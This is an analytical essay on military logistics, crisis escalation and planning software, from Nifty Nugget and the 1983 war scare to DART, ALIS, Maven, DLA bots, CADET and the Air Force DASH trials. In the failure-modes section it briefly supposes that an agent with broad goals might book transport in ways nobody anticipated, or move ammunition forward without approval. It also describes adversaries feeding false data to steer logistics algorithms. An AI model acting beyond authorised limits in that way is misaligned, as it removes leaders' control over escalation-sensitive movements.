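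Once the simulated attack began, the participants had to fit these arrangements together quickly and failed. USTRANSCOM, the transport command that the US later created, describes a lack of flexibility when the exercise required several kinds of transport at once. Its history says that the plans for mobilisation and deployment "fell apart" and that military and civilian participants badly misunderstood each other. According to *The Power Projection Shortfall* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the 400,000 soldiers in the simulation ran out of artillery shells and tank rounds and died within the first few weeks. When the exercise ended, their supplies were still crossing the Atlantic or waiting in US ports.

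A failure like that could escalate a real war even if nobody misread a troop movement. NATO relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons if its conventional defence collapsed. Running out of shells would have forced its leaders to decide within weeks whether to carry out that threat, for reasons that had little to do with the enemy's intentions.

The exercise's two main recommendations were that the transport agencies report directly to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, and that the chiefs appoint a single manager for deployment. In 1979 the chiefs set up a Joint Deployment Agency to bring the services' deployment procedures together, but it could not do so because it had little power to make them use the tools it offered. Burns (1989), in *The U.S. Transportation Command*, dates the activation of a new headquarters to October 1987 and its formal start as a unified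 command to October 1988. Putting one organisation in charge had taken nearly ten years. DART, the deployment planning tool, followed within a few years.

Nifty Nugget's contribution to the reforms is uncertain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Up From Nifty Nugget* says it led directly to draft registration, more attention to airlift and sealift, and regular mobilisation exercises. The article also says that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran, both in 1979, drove these changes.

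People also disagree about whether to call the exercise a failure. Katherine Kuzminski, lead author on a mobilisation report, told Military Times in *What is Nifty Nugget* (2025) that headlines of the time had called it a total failure but that "as an exercise, it was not a failure". The army was lost only in simulation, and the planners learned where the ammunition was stuck. The US defence act of December 2025 revives the exercise, which will face some mundane obstacles, such as getting large numbers of reservists through medical and dental checks before they can deploy.

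### RYAN and Able Archer, 1983

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, started running a program that tried to measure by computer how close the Soviet Union was to being attacked. It worked on the premise that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. The program was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The fullest public description of it is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the US government partly declassified in 2015.

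The program held about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, which reportedly reflected what Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees updated the data. The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to it. The specialists thought that a Soviet score of 60 would be safe and that 70 would give a comfortable margin. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Below 40, which the specialists considered critical, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

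According to a partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of falling below 40. The censors removed the origin of this claim, and the board found no evidence that the model was connected to any military plan. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top political body, reportedly received results every month, but the board could not tell how much they influenced the leaders' thinking. It suspected that a numerical index would have appealed to them, since nearly all had trained as engineers.

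An index of this kind can raise an alarm when nobody has moved a soldier. Suppose Soviet power starts at 45 and grows by 2 per cent a year while American power grows by 5 per cent. The score after *n* years is

45 × (1.02 / 1.05)^*n*.

The score falls below 40 in the fifth year, even though the Soviet Union has grown stronger every year and the United States may have done nothing but build factories. These growth rates are invented, but any score that measures one country against a faster-growing rival will fall in this way.

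Alongside the model, the KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. They were to collect plans for enemy deployments and mobilisations and logistic data about President Reagan's airborne headquarters, and to find out which airfields would serve it. Stranger requirements included watching the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. A directive of February 1983 estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike. Officers had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new.

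According to the board, nobody in the KGB's London office who worked on the reports believed an attack was near, and two officers complained that Moscow was mistaken. The two thought their own office might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demand for them. If so, Moscow's own fears had shaped the reports it received.

Soviet leaders meanwhile tried to shorten the time their forces needed to respond. In 1981 the navy cut the time allowed for missile submarines under repair to be ready to launch from eight days to 48 hours. Army missile brigades, which had needed a day or more to reach full readiness in the late 1970s, now had to do so in eight hours. Changes at storage sites halved the time needed to remove nuclear warheads. The board interprets these steps as protection against a surprise attack. A NATO officer who saw them without that explanation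 could reasonably have concluded that the Soviet Union was learning to strike faster.

NATO held Able Archer, its yearly exercise in nuclear release procedures, from 7 to 11 November 1983. It was mainly a headquarters exercise, but that year it included messages simulating a move from normal readiness to general alert. Some US units also used real equipment, and crews taxied aircraft carrying dummy nuclear warheads out of their hangars. Able Archer came at the end of Autumn Forge, a larger series of manoeuvres that had moved real troops. Soviet intelligence therefore saw a troop movement, then rising alert levels, then a rehearsal of nuclear launch procedures.

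The Soviet response to Able Archer 83 was unusually large. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, well above the number for earlier Able Archer exercises. The military suspended other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some aircraft were kept at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. Most of this was transport and maintenance work. The alert had apparently ended by 11 November.

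The NATO officers running the exercise saw signs of the Soviet alert and did nothing. The board says they acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them what the changes in Soviet behaviour might mean. In the step model of planners reacting to each other, their reaction coefficient *k* was zero. If they had raised the readiness of their own forces in reply, Soviet intelligence would have received the confirmation it was looking for.

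The National Security Archive's *1983 War Scare Declassified Real* (2015) concludes from the board's review that the scare was genuine. Soviet documents that the archive published in 2018 support the view that senior people feared, to varying degrees, a first strike under cover of the autumn exercises.

Other evidence suggests that war was not close. US intelligence concluded in two 1984 estimates that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict, and it treated their statements as propaganda. It had not found the large-scale preparations that analysts expected the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to make before an attack. *WarGames for real* (2021), an article that takes the danger seriously, acknowledges studies that play down the Soviet reaction. The historian Simon Miles has argued, from Eastern bloc archives, that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack that November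 and that RYAN was not yet working as a warning system.

The board thought the 1984 estimates were far too confident and doubted that US intelligence would have detected every preparation. But it called its own account a "plausible interpretation" and found the depth of Soviet concern hard to gauge. There is good evidence that some Soviet leaders were really afraid, but much weaker evidence that they came close to ordering an attack, since an alert in part of the air force that lasted about a week falls far short of mobilising for a world war. Both sides used logistics to judge the threat, with Soviet officers searching for signs of Western mobilisation and American analysts reassured by not seeing the Soviet kind.

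### Blood supplies near Ukraine, 2022

Analysts had more success with such a test in January 2022. Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and governments disagreed about whether it intended to invade. Troop numbers were poor evidence of what would happen next, because Russia had also gathered a large force there in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn part of it without attacking.

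On 28 January, three US officials disclosed that Russia's build-up near Ukraine now included blood supplies, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia moves blood supplies near Ukraine, adding to U.S. concern, officials say* (2022). Current and former officials called such supplies a critical indicator of whether Russia was ready to invade. A few days later, DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) noted that Russia was also moving food towards the border.

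There are practical reasons to take blood supplies seriously. An exercise can use field hospitals and pretend casualties, but it needs little real blood. Refrigerated red cells keep for only about six weeks, so an army that moves them forward must soon use, replace or waste them. Jervis made a similar point about railways, which alarmed neighbours most when they had no commercial use.

Ukraine's government tried to calm things down after reports of Russian blood supplies at the border. In Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*, the defence ministry said the claim was unconfirmed, came from anonymous officials, and might be part of Russia's information warfare against Ukraine. Two US defence officials then confirmed the reports in CNN's *US officials*, although one urged caution about what the blood meant. Russia invaded on 24 February, 27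 days after the first report.

The officials were right to worry, but one success does not show how reliable the indicator is, because that depends on how often armies move blood without invading. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of invasion at 40 per cent and thinks an army about to invade would move blood 90 per cent of the time. If a bluffing army would do so 5 per cent of the time, a report of blood being moved raises the chance of invasion to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.03), or about 92 per cent. If a bluffing army would do so half the time, the chance rises only to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.30), or about 55 per cent.

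Nobody has published the figures needed to choose between these assumptions. Publicity may also have weakened the indicator. Governments now know that the United States watches for blood supplies, and one that wants to make a bluff convincing could send a few refrigerated lorries for much less than the cost of an armoured division.

### How far these cases apply to planning software

Historians remember these episodes because a war or a scandal followed, or because people feared that one might. Governments have moved forces many times without anything happening, and hardly anyone studies those occasions. The four cases can therefore show how a plan or a movement may affect a crisis, but not how often it does.

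These cases favour automation in some respects. When Moltke told the Kaiser "it cannot be done", his answer was persuasive because a new railway schedule took a year to write. If software could produce one overnight, a ruler could ask for an alternative and get it, and a staff could keep several plans current with little effort. Moving the bread and shells would still take days, and a general who disliked the alternative could still find reasons against it, but a claim like Moltke's would be easier to check.

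The Nifty Nugget exercise suggests that getting the services to agree may be a bigger difficulty than speed of calculation. The Joint Deployment Agency had software but couldn't make the services use it, and better scheduling would not have settled whether the Army or the Navy had first claim on a ship. If several organisations each adopt their own planning tools today, they could reproduce the same disagreement much faster.

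RYAN is the only one of the four cases in which a computer helped to judge an adversary, and it worked at the lowest delegation level. People supplied its data and chose its weights. Current systems can draft courses of action, which RYAN could not, so its failings do not prove that current systems share them. The risk most likely to carry over comes from the people who supply the data. Officers who must report every fortnight to superiors who already expect an attack would give a modern system poor evidence too.

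In these cases, no software wrote the list of plans from which a leader chose or sent a movement order that nobody had approved. Moltke, the Tsar and the officers running Able Archer were the ones who refused, hesitated or did nothing. The Tsar had most of a day to change his mind and then return to his original decision.

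## Automated logistics systems in service and their failures

### DART and the Gulf crisis

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, US Transportation Command (Transcom), which manages military transport worldwide, had to plan the movement of a large force to Saudi Arabia. Researchers were already building it a planning tool, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which began as a DARPA project to show what AI research could do for transport planners. According to BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), a final report by one of the firms that developed DART, work started early in 1990. The developers demonstrated their ideas on 25 July and again on 3 August, installed a first version at Transcom in mid-August, and spent the autumn and winter adapting it to the crisis.

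Planners could already do most of what DART did, but slowly. A medium-sized deployment database held about 7,000 movement requirements, each a unit or a batch of cargo with its own dates and route, and a large one held 40,000. Berliner and colleagues write that on the older systems, creating or changing such a database often took longer than the crisis it was meant to address.

With DART, a planner first copied the deployment database from the military's worldwide command network onto a workstation. Standard searches found records with common errors or contradictions. The planner then described the transport available, including the number of aircraft and ships of each type, the ports, and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open. A simulation moved the cargo with those resources, and graphs compared the arrivals with the dates in the plan. If some cargo arrived late, the planner could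 select every record with a shared feature, such as the same port, change them all with one command, and run the simulation again. In the example of the port that is too small, DART would have shown 2,000 tons still waiting on day 20. A planner who thought of using the port near the frontier could have tested it quickly, but DART would not have suggested it.

Berliner and colleagues say that the time between running a simulation and acting on its results fell from days to minutes. According to BBN's later report, DART made a smaller gain, cutting routine analysis of a plan from three days to one. Both figures could be right, because a simulation can finish in minutes while the staff still need hours to check the data, discuss the results and decide what to change. The 1992 design targets were also in hours, with six allowed for editing and refining a medium-sized database in a crisis and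 two for analysing three courses of action. Political leaders need to know how long the whole staff takes, so the three-days-to-one estimate is more useful to them. Both estimates come from BBN staff or their partners, who had an interest in DART's success.

DART could also have helped leaders who wanted to wait. Berliner and colleagues report that it fully supported analysis of how a delay for political reasons would affect a deployment. A president who wanted to hold the ships for three days could have learned the consequences if someone had requested that analysis.

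The 1992 version could not write a plan from scratch. But early that year, the researchers demonstrated a longer chain of programs at US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East. The first program, SOCAP, helped staff generate several courses of action. The second turned the list of major units into a detailed deployment database by adding support units and supplies according to rules. DART then tested whether the available transport could move everything. In the demonstration, software covered most of the steps from a commander's aim to a movement list, more than three decades before newer efforts such as Thunderforge. The second program also recorded the justification for each support unit it added, so if a rival had objected to a fuel company near its border, staff could have looked up why the company was on the list.

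### The claim that DART repaid 30 years of research

DART is best known for the claim that it saved enough money in the Gulf to repay 30 years of DARPA's spending on AI research. The claim appears in a 1994 US Commerce Department report, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which states that DART "reportedly more than offset" that spending. The passage gives no figure for the savings or the spending and does not explain the comparison.

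The word "reportedly" points to an earlier source, probably ARPA itself, since Waltz attributes the claim to the agency in *Artificial Intelligence*, a short 1996 survey. If so, the estimate came from the organisation that had paid for DART. ARPA also had a reason to advertise a success because, according to the Commerce Department, the defence community was under growing pressure to show results as budgets fell.

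Tate (1996) enlarged the claim in *Smart Planning*, while introducing a collection of papers from the same research programme. Tate cited the Commerce Department but wrote that DART had paid back all US government investment in AI over 30 years, whereas the department had mentioned only ARPA's money. The department's description of DART's role was already generous, since it credited DART with scheduling the movement of all US personnel and materials from Europe to Saudi Arabia. BBN, which had good reason to promote DART, wrote only that the system helped with "portions of this operation".

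The Commerce Department put the Defense Department's spending on AI research at about $125 million a year between 1989 and 1994. If ARPA had spent an average of only a fifth of that, $25 million a year, for 30 years, DART would have had to save more than $750 million, mostly within a few months, for the repayment claim to be true. Savings that large are conceivable because the Gulf deployment was so expensive. There is reasonable evidence that DART saved planners time, but almost none that it repaid ARPA's spending on AI. Establishing that would require an estimate of what the same movement would have cost without DART, and none of these sources includes one.

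### ALIS and the F-35's parts records

DART worked on plans that staff could correct before using them, but software that tracks individual aircraft parts needs correct records every day, and the F-35 fighter's logistics system often lacked them. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, built that system, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), to combine maintenance, spare parts, training records and mission planning. "Autonomic" referred to the hope that the aircraft would report its own faults and the system would arrange for the right part and mechanic with little human effort.

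Many F-35 parts come with an electronic logbook that records their history and remaining flying time. When a mechanic fits a part, ALIS uses the logbook to help determine whether the aircraft can fly. If the logbook is missing or wrong, the system can mark the aircraft as unfit even if the part is new and correctly installed. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that Lockheed Martin had delivered spare parts without usable logbooks, and estimated that the resulting extra work had cost the department up to $303 million since 2015.

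The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, visited F-35 bases and described the workarounds in a 2020 report. Staff tracked parts by hand and re-entered data. One Air Force unit estimated it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on such tasks, equivalent to about 22 full-time employees. Squadron leaders sometimes flew aircraft that ALIS had marked as grounded, because they knew the records were wrong and they had missions to fly.

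These officers overruled the system, usually with good reason, whereas the usual worry about automation bias is that people will defer to it. But frequent false alarms are also dangerous, because they can lead commanders to dismiss real faults. If 95 of every 100 groundings come from faulty records, a commander who ignores all 100 will send up five aircraft with real faults.

Bad readiness data could also affect how much force a government sends. If missing logbooks made squadrons with 17 flyable aircraft each appear to have only 12, planners who needed 34 aircraft would send three squadrons instead of two. A rival would then see a larger force than the mission required. Nobody has shown that ALIS influenced a deployment in this way. The auditors documented the wrong records, the lost hours and the decisions to fly regardless, but any effect on a crisis is inferred from those findings.

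In January 2020 the Pentagon announced a replacement for ALIS, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), and aimed to have it fully working by the end of 2022. The Government Accountability Office criticised the department for having no strategy that set out the goals, risks and costs of the change. ALIS was still in service when the deadline passed. By 2023, squadrons had begun to receive smaller and faster ODIN computers that still ran ALIS software, and the programme was replacing the old system in stages. The new hardware helps with slow screens but does not solve the problem of parts without logbooks.

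### Resupply without a pilot

Carrying cargo is one job that software has done in war with little supervision. From late 2011 to 2014, the US Marine Corps used two uncrewed K-MAX helicopters to supply bases in Afghanistan, partly to keep trucks off roads where insurgents planted bombs. People chose the load, the destination and the route. The helicopter then flew itself while an operator on the ground watched and could intervene. The two aircraft moved more than 4.5 million pounds (about 2,000 tonnes) of cargo. One of them crashed during a delivery in June 2013, injuring no one.

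The Taliban had no air force and no radar network, so K-MAX's record is weak evidence about contested logistics against another state. *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (Hlad, 2026) reports on the US Army's use of uncrewed boats in a region where a rival state could track or seize them. Because no crew is at risk, losing an uncrewed boat would probably create less pressure to retaliate than losing a crewed one, but a government might also send one into waters where it would hesitate to send sailors.

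### Maven and the Iran war

Much of the newest US logistics software runs on the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Defense Department effort that began in 2017 by using AI to analyse drone video. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the system combines satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence in a single interface. Its image-recognition models help users find and follow possible targets.

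The platform is built on what Palantir calls an ontology, a layer that connects entries in many datasets to the real objects they describe. One database might list a ship's position, another its cargo and a third the date a unit expects that cargo. Once the ontology has linked all three to the same ship, a programmer can quickly build an app that finds late ammunition, without first working out how the databases fit together. The ontology also lets the same platform show an officer a target to strike and a ship to unload, although public debate treats targeting and logistics as separate subjects.

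Maven has spread quickly. More than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official in a story linked from DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). That figure does not measure how many of them plan logistics or how much they rely on Maven's answers. NATO bought a version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. In *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026), officials predict that a new reporting tool will end the Marine Corps' habit of collecting plenty of data but getting too little information from it.

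Transcom was an early user. When the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its war against Iran, in February 2026, the command moved data scientists and engineers onto its operations floor from another building, where they had received requests by email. Ryan Samuelson, Transcom's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that they produced roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks. He had asked them to deliver a basic working version of each app within 24 hours and then improve it as users responded. Some of the apps were still in use in the autumn.

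One tool helped Transcom's political adviser, who was receiving hundreds of pages of State Department cables. It picked out and summarised those likely to affect the command's work, such as cables about access to foreign bases or limits on flying over a country. Another let the commander, General Randall Reed, ask each morning what had happened in the past 24 hours. In about 15 seconds it produced a summary of movements, including how many had run late. Samuelson said four or five people had previously needed hours to prepare this summary.

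Both tools only summarise, but the one for cables deals directly with politics. A transport planner needs to know whether an ally has refused permission for a flight to avoid an incident. Having users beside the programmers was a sensible way to catch mistakes that anyone could see on a screen, but it would be less effective at catching a missing cable, because the adviser would have to know about the cable to report it missing.

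Samuelson said the general aim was to "shape outcomes ahead of when you need to actually move". That could support the stabilising case for automation, if leaders use the time to consider alternatives. It could equally mean placing aircraft and stocks early, so that the move is already partly complete when leaders discuss it. His examples don't show which happened in the Iran war. All of the speed figures come from him, and he gave no error rates for his examples.

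### Clerical bots and a decision engine

The Defense Logistics Agency buys, stores and distributes supplies for the US armed forces. Its chief information officer said that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously (Konkel, 2026, *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). An AI agent is usually a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal, so this sounds like the agency has transferred a lot of authority to software.

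On its website, the Defense Logistics Agency also counts nearly 200 automations, but describes them more modestly as robotic process automation, which normally means software that follows a fixed script to do repetitive computer work. The agency's *DLA News Archive* (2026) describes employees building bots that process data around the clock and free their colleagues for other tasks. Because the numbers are similar, the two counts may largely cover the same bots under different names, though the agency has not confirmed this.

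The agency estimates that its automations save 300,000 working hours a year, or about 1,500 hours per bot, which is three quarters of one employee's working year. The savings are valuable, but the work looks much more like form-filling than campaign planning. The agency also says some bots run "without human error". A script doesn't make typing mistakes, but if someone writes the wrong rule, the script will apply it every time.

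A bot that follows a script can fail in very different ways from one that chooses its own steps. A scripted bot that reorders tyres can order too many, while an agent with a broad instruction to prevent shortages and access to a transport booking system might do so in a way nobody anticipated. Adarryl Roberts, the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer, has been cautious about replacing scripted bots with agents. He told an industry panel in February 2026 that "not every problem is an AI problem" (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*).

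The US Marines in the Pacific are testing a tool that is closer to operational planning. To find out whether a deployed unit has what it needs, a Marine planner has to search several databases, compare supply levels with maintenance records, and put the results in a spreadsheet. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, wants its "logistics decision engine" to make this easier across a whole theatre, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). The name suggests that the tool will rank or recommend solutions as well as collect data, which would leave planners much less of the choice than if it only reported shortages.

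### How much these systems decide

The delegation levels separate systems that headlines tend to group together. A single system can also sit at different levels for different tasks.

| System | Delegation level | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| DART, 1990–92 | Summarises: it shows whether cargo will arrive on time | Which forces go, by what route, and how to fix a delay |
| ALIS | Recommends: it marks aircraft as fit or unfit to fly | Whether to fly anyway |
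| K-MAX | Acts unless vetoed: it flies a set route | The cargo, destination and route |
| Transcom's movement and cable tools | Summarises | What to do about the news |
| Defense Logistics Agency bots | Acts without asking, on routine data tasks | Which tasks to automate, and by what rules |
| Marines' decision engine, in testing | Summarises, and probably recommends | Whether and how to resupply a unit |

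No public account of these systems describes software ordering a deployment by itself, so software that starts moving a brigade before leaders have decided is still hypothetical. The least supervised programs do narrow jobs, such as flying to a place that a person selected. Programs closer to decisions about forces inform people or test their plans.

This evidence is useful but limited by its sources. BBN's staff and partners described DART, Samuelson described Transcom's apps, and the Defense Logistics Agency described its own bots. These accounts mostly report time saved. ALIS is the only one of these systems that independent auditors examined at length, and the only one with a long public list of failures. The F-35 programme's software may have been unusually bad, or the other systems might look worse if auditors examined them for as long.

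A government could hardly hide that software had sent thousands of soldiers abroad without permission, because ships, families and foreign ports would be involved. It could much more easily hide that a program had moved some ammunition to a forward depot a week early. A log of which movements began with a software suggestion, and who approved them, would help show whether such unauthorized movements have happened.

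### How logistics software can fail

ALIS is the clearest case of bad data, because auditors traced costs and risky decisions to wrong or missing records. Berliner and colleagues, who helped develop DART, warned that once planners could easily inspect their databases, the military might need to make the data more accurate. Faster software leaves people less time to notice such errors before they affect a plan, though it doesn't create them.

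Relevant data are also scarce in war. In a September 2026 speech that DefenseScoop reported, Reed named scarce data and "flawed synthetic data" among Transcom's difficulties. Synthetic data are artificial records that developers use to train or test a system when they lack real ones. If developers generate them from peacetime shipping, for example, the records will show every port working and no tankers lost. A program trained on these records could recommend a plan with no spare capacity. Reed did not describe an actual case of this.

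Reed also warned about predictable routing. Commercial supply chains save money through regular routes and just-in-time deliveries, and he called this a "self-induced vulnerability" because an adversary can study the pattern and attack it. If software always picks the fastest road, anyone with a map and similar software can work out where the convoy will be. Reed wants AI to help randomise routes and "push" supplies forward, which means sending them based on a forecast instead of waiting for units to ask.

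Random routes make an ambush harder, but they could make inadvertent escalation more likely. Suppose the software picks one of five ports at random for each shipment, and one of the five is near a rival's frontier. Over ten shipments, there is about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) that military cargo arrives at the frontier port at least once, although nobody decided to send it there. Irregular movements also remove a source of reassurance, because an analyst who has watched the same ships use the same port for years can recognise a routine delivery. Planners can avoid the first problem by taking sensitive ports off the software's list, but the second is harder to avoid because randomising is meant to confuse the rival.

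Reed said that adversaries might deliberately manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". Roberts has made it a priority to secure small suppliers and protect the agency's AI-driven decision processes, according to GovCIO Media's *DLA CIO*. Neither official gave an example of an enemy who had manipulated a US logistics system in this way.

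An adversary that discovers that a logistics program avoids damaged roads could send false reports of damage to steer convoys towards the one road it can attack. False readings from ship trackers might make a harmless fleet seem to be gathering, and a program that forecasts ammunition use might then recommend moving shells forward. The rival would see a real movement of shells, though false data had caused it. A third country could do this to two rivals at once. Armies deceived each other with dummy tanks and false radio traffic long before computers, and human analysts fell for it. But a trick that works on one copy of a program is likely to work on every other copy until someone changes the program.

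Automated summaries can omit important information even without an adversary's interference. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 important cables arrive each day and a tool has a 98 per cent chance of including each one. The chance that all 20 appear is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent, so at least one would be missing roughly one day in three. A tired person reading hundreds of pages would miss things too, but a staff officer who has skimmed the full pile may remember an odd cable later, when it turns out to matter, which is impossible for someone who has read only a summary that left it out.

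The choice of what to count can also hide movements that matter for escalation. Transcom's daily summary gave the commander the number of late movements, which would not include cargo that reached a politically sensitive port two days early. Leaders worried about escalation would want a list of movements near a frontier or ahead of schedule, and software could produce that just as quickly if someone asked for it. There is no public evidence that an omission from one of these summaries caused trouble in the Iran war.

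Transcom's reliance on Maven is another risk, because a customer with no alternative is in a weak position if the supplier raises its prices or the system fails. Samuelson praised the platform as the most powerful tool available and said that there was "not much else, at least right now, on the market" that could do the same job. Early DART workstations had no automatic backup, so staff had to copy their files by hand, and a failure could destroy one office's work. If Maven stopped working during a crisis, planners might lose the movement summary, the cable tool and dozens of other apps together. The four or five people who used to prepare the morning summary could take over again if they were still there and still knew how. No source here reports such a breakdown.

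Sharing one platform can also make mistakes harder to detect. If the record of a ship's position is wrong, every app that uses it will be wrong in the same way, and an officer who compares two apps will find that they agree. Searching several databases by hand is tedious, but the Marine planner who does it will sometimes find that one contradicts another and phone someone to find out why. A decision engine could preserve this check by showing planners where its sources conflict.

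## Trials of planning software against human staffs

Most of the programs now used in US military logistics report, sort or carry things, and human staffs still write the plans. Developers have tried to automate more of that work since the 1990s, and a few have compared their software's plans with those written by officers.

### CADET and the blind test

One of the oldest and most careful comparisons concerns the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), which Carnegie Group began building for the US Army in 1996 (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016, *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*). The tool handles a slow stage of planning in which three or four officers turn a commander's idea into a timed plan for a brigade or division. They record the plan in a synchronisation matrix, a grid with time across the top and jobs such as manoeuvre, intelligence and logistics down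 the side.

The commander supplies a sketch map and a short written statement, for example that a task force will attack along a certain route and destroy an enemy battalion. An officer enters these as 2 to 20 high-level tasks, along with the units on each side, the passable terrain and whatever the staff expect the enemy to do. CADET picks out the most important and most constrained tasks and breaks them into smaller ones, about 10 to 20 at a time. It assigns units and times, finds routes, and estimates losses and fuel and ammunition use for each batch before starting the next. Working in small batches helps because the parts of a plan depend on each other. A longer route burns more fuel, which may require a resupply stop, which may delay the attack.

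CADET generates enemy reactions from rules that experts wrote. When one unit moves forward through another unit's defensive line, enemy artillery can hit both, so CADET looks for enemy guns within range and adds an enemy bombardment to the plan. The bombardment triggers another rule, which adds tasks to locate the guns and fire back. The chain stops there because the experts thought further guesses about the enemy were too uncertain to be worth planning for.

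When a plan runs short of time or supplies, CADET finishes it without going back to try alternatives, highlights the parts that don't work, and leaves the officer to fix them or accept the risk. A run took about 20 seconds on a laptop and produced up to 500 scheduled actions.

As combat units advance, CADET recalculates how long resupply takes and prompts the planner to move supply vehicles forward when the distance gets too great. This is sound advice during a battle, but before a war the same rule could produce a forward build-up that alarms a rival. CADET's loss estimates rest largely on military opinion. The developers started with a published formula, found that its results did not match what users expected, and adjusted it with the help of expert panels until they did.

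*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a blind test of the planning software CADET from the early 2000s. The researchers took five brigade attack scenarios from Army exercises, along with the matrices that human staffs had written for them. CADET planned the same five attacks, and a retired officer changed or deleted no more than 2 to 3 per cent of its entries. The researchers then prepared two versions of each plan. They made one look human by leaving in or adding spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms, and the other look computer-generated by using a uniform style.

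This produced 20 packages. Nine judges, mostly serving Army and Marine officers, were each assigned four to grade. Nobody told them how the plans had been made, and no judge saw the same scenario twice. They gave each plan separate grades for correctness and feasibility, for completeness, and for how it compared with typical Army work. A grade of 5 meant typical quality. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. The difference was not statistically significant.

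That result is often easy to misread. "Not significant" means that chance could explain the gap, which is a much weaker finding than equal quality. If all nine judges graded four plans, there were 36 evaluations, or about 18 for each side. Treating them as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67.

The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 1.5 points in the humans' favour to about 1.1 in CADET's. On a ten-point scale, this means either side's plans could have been clearly better. The researchers would have needed about 63 evaluations of each side's plans for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of one point. To show that the plans were equally good, they would also have had to choose beforehand the largest loss of quality the Army could accept, and then find that the whole interval stayed within it.

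The scores for different versions of the same plans also give a sense of how noisy the grades were. The human plans averaged 4.4 overall but 3.9 in their original style, which implies that they averaged about 4.9 after the researchers tidied the spelling and abbreviations. This one-point difference is five times the gap between the officers and the computer, although with about nine evaluations of each version it may also be due to chance.

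The evidence on speed is stronger, but nobody timed the human staffs. People familiar with similar exercises estimated that four or five officers would have needed three to four hours, or about 16 person-hours in all. CADET took about 0.4 person-hours, with less than 2 minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of review, not counting the time to enter the sketch. Kott and colleagues call the gain "almost two orders of magnitude", which is generous for a factor of 40. In elapsed time, the gain is closer to tenfold, from about three and a half hours to 22 minutes. Elapsed time is the more useful measure for judging how long leaders have to think.

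A bigger weakness is that the judges only read the plans, which were never tested against an opponent. Kott and Ownby (2015) report in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* that reviewers thought the plans anticipated the enemy several moves ahead, but that CADET has no mechanism for looking ahead and its apparent foresight is "largely an illusion". The software works backwards from the key events in the commander's sketch, cannot reason about deception, and does not account for politics. If experienced officers can mistake a set of rules for foresight, their approval of a plan on paper is weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent.

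A further trial at Fort Leavenworth gave one team of eight officers a set of decision aids that included CADET, while another eight planned by hand. The team with the software finished much faster, the plans were of comparable quality, and the observers found no sign that the software encouraged planning by the book. But with only one team on each side, there is no way to separate the effect of the software from differences between the teams.

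In 2008, DARPA tried to build a system called Deep Green that would keep planning during a battle. The commander would draw a plan on a screen, and a simulator named Blitzkrieg would work out where it might lead. Another program, Crystal Ball, would use reports from the field to update these projections and pick out the most useful choices. The Army never fielded the complete system.

### The Air Force's sprints

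The US Air Force has run a newer series of comparisons, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In a typical two-week event in Las Vegas, software teams watch battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, and build tools to help them. The organisers then compare how crews perform with and without the tools. Most of the published results come from articles by Deb Henley of Air Force public affairs and from interviews with the officers in charge.

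| Experiment | Job of the software | Speed | Number of options | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List the actions available against an aircraft, ship or unit | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid ones | Errors on par with humans |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for humans | 10, against 3 for humans | On par with humans; 70% in one case |
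| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for humans | No figure | 97% for the best tool, 48% for humans |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three jobs in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure | No figure |
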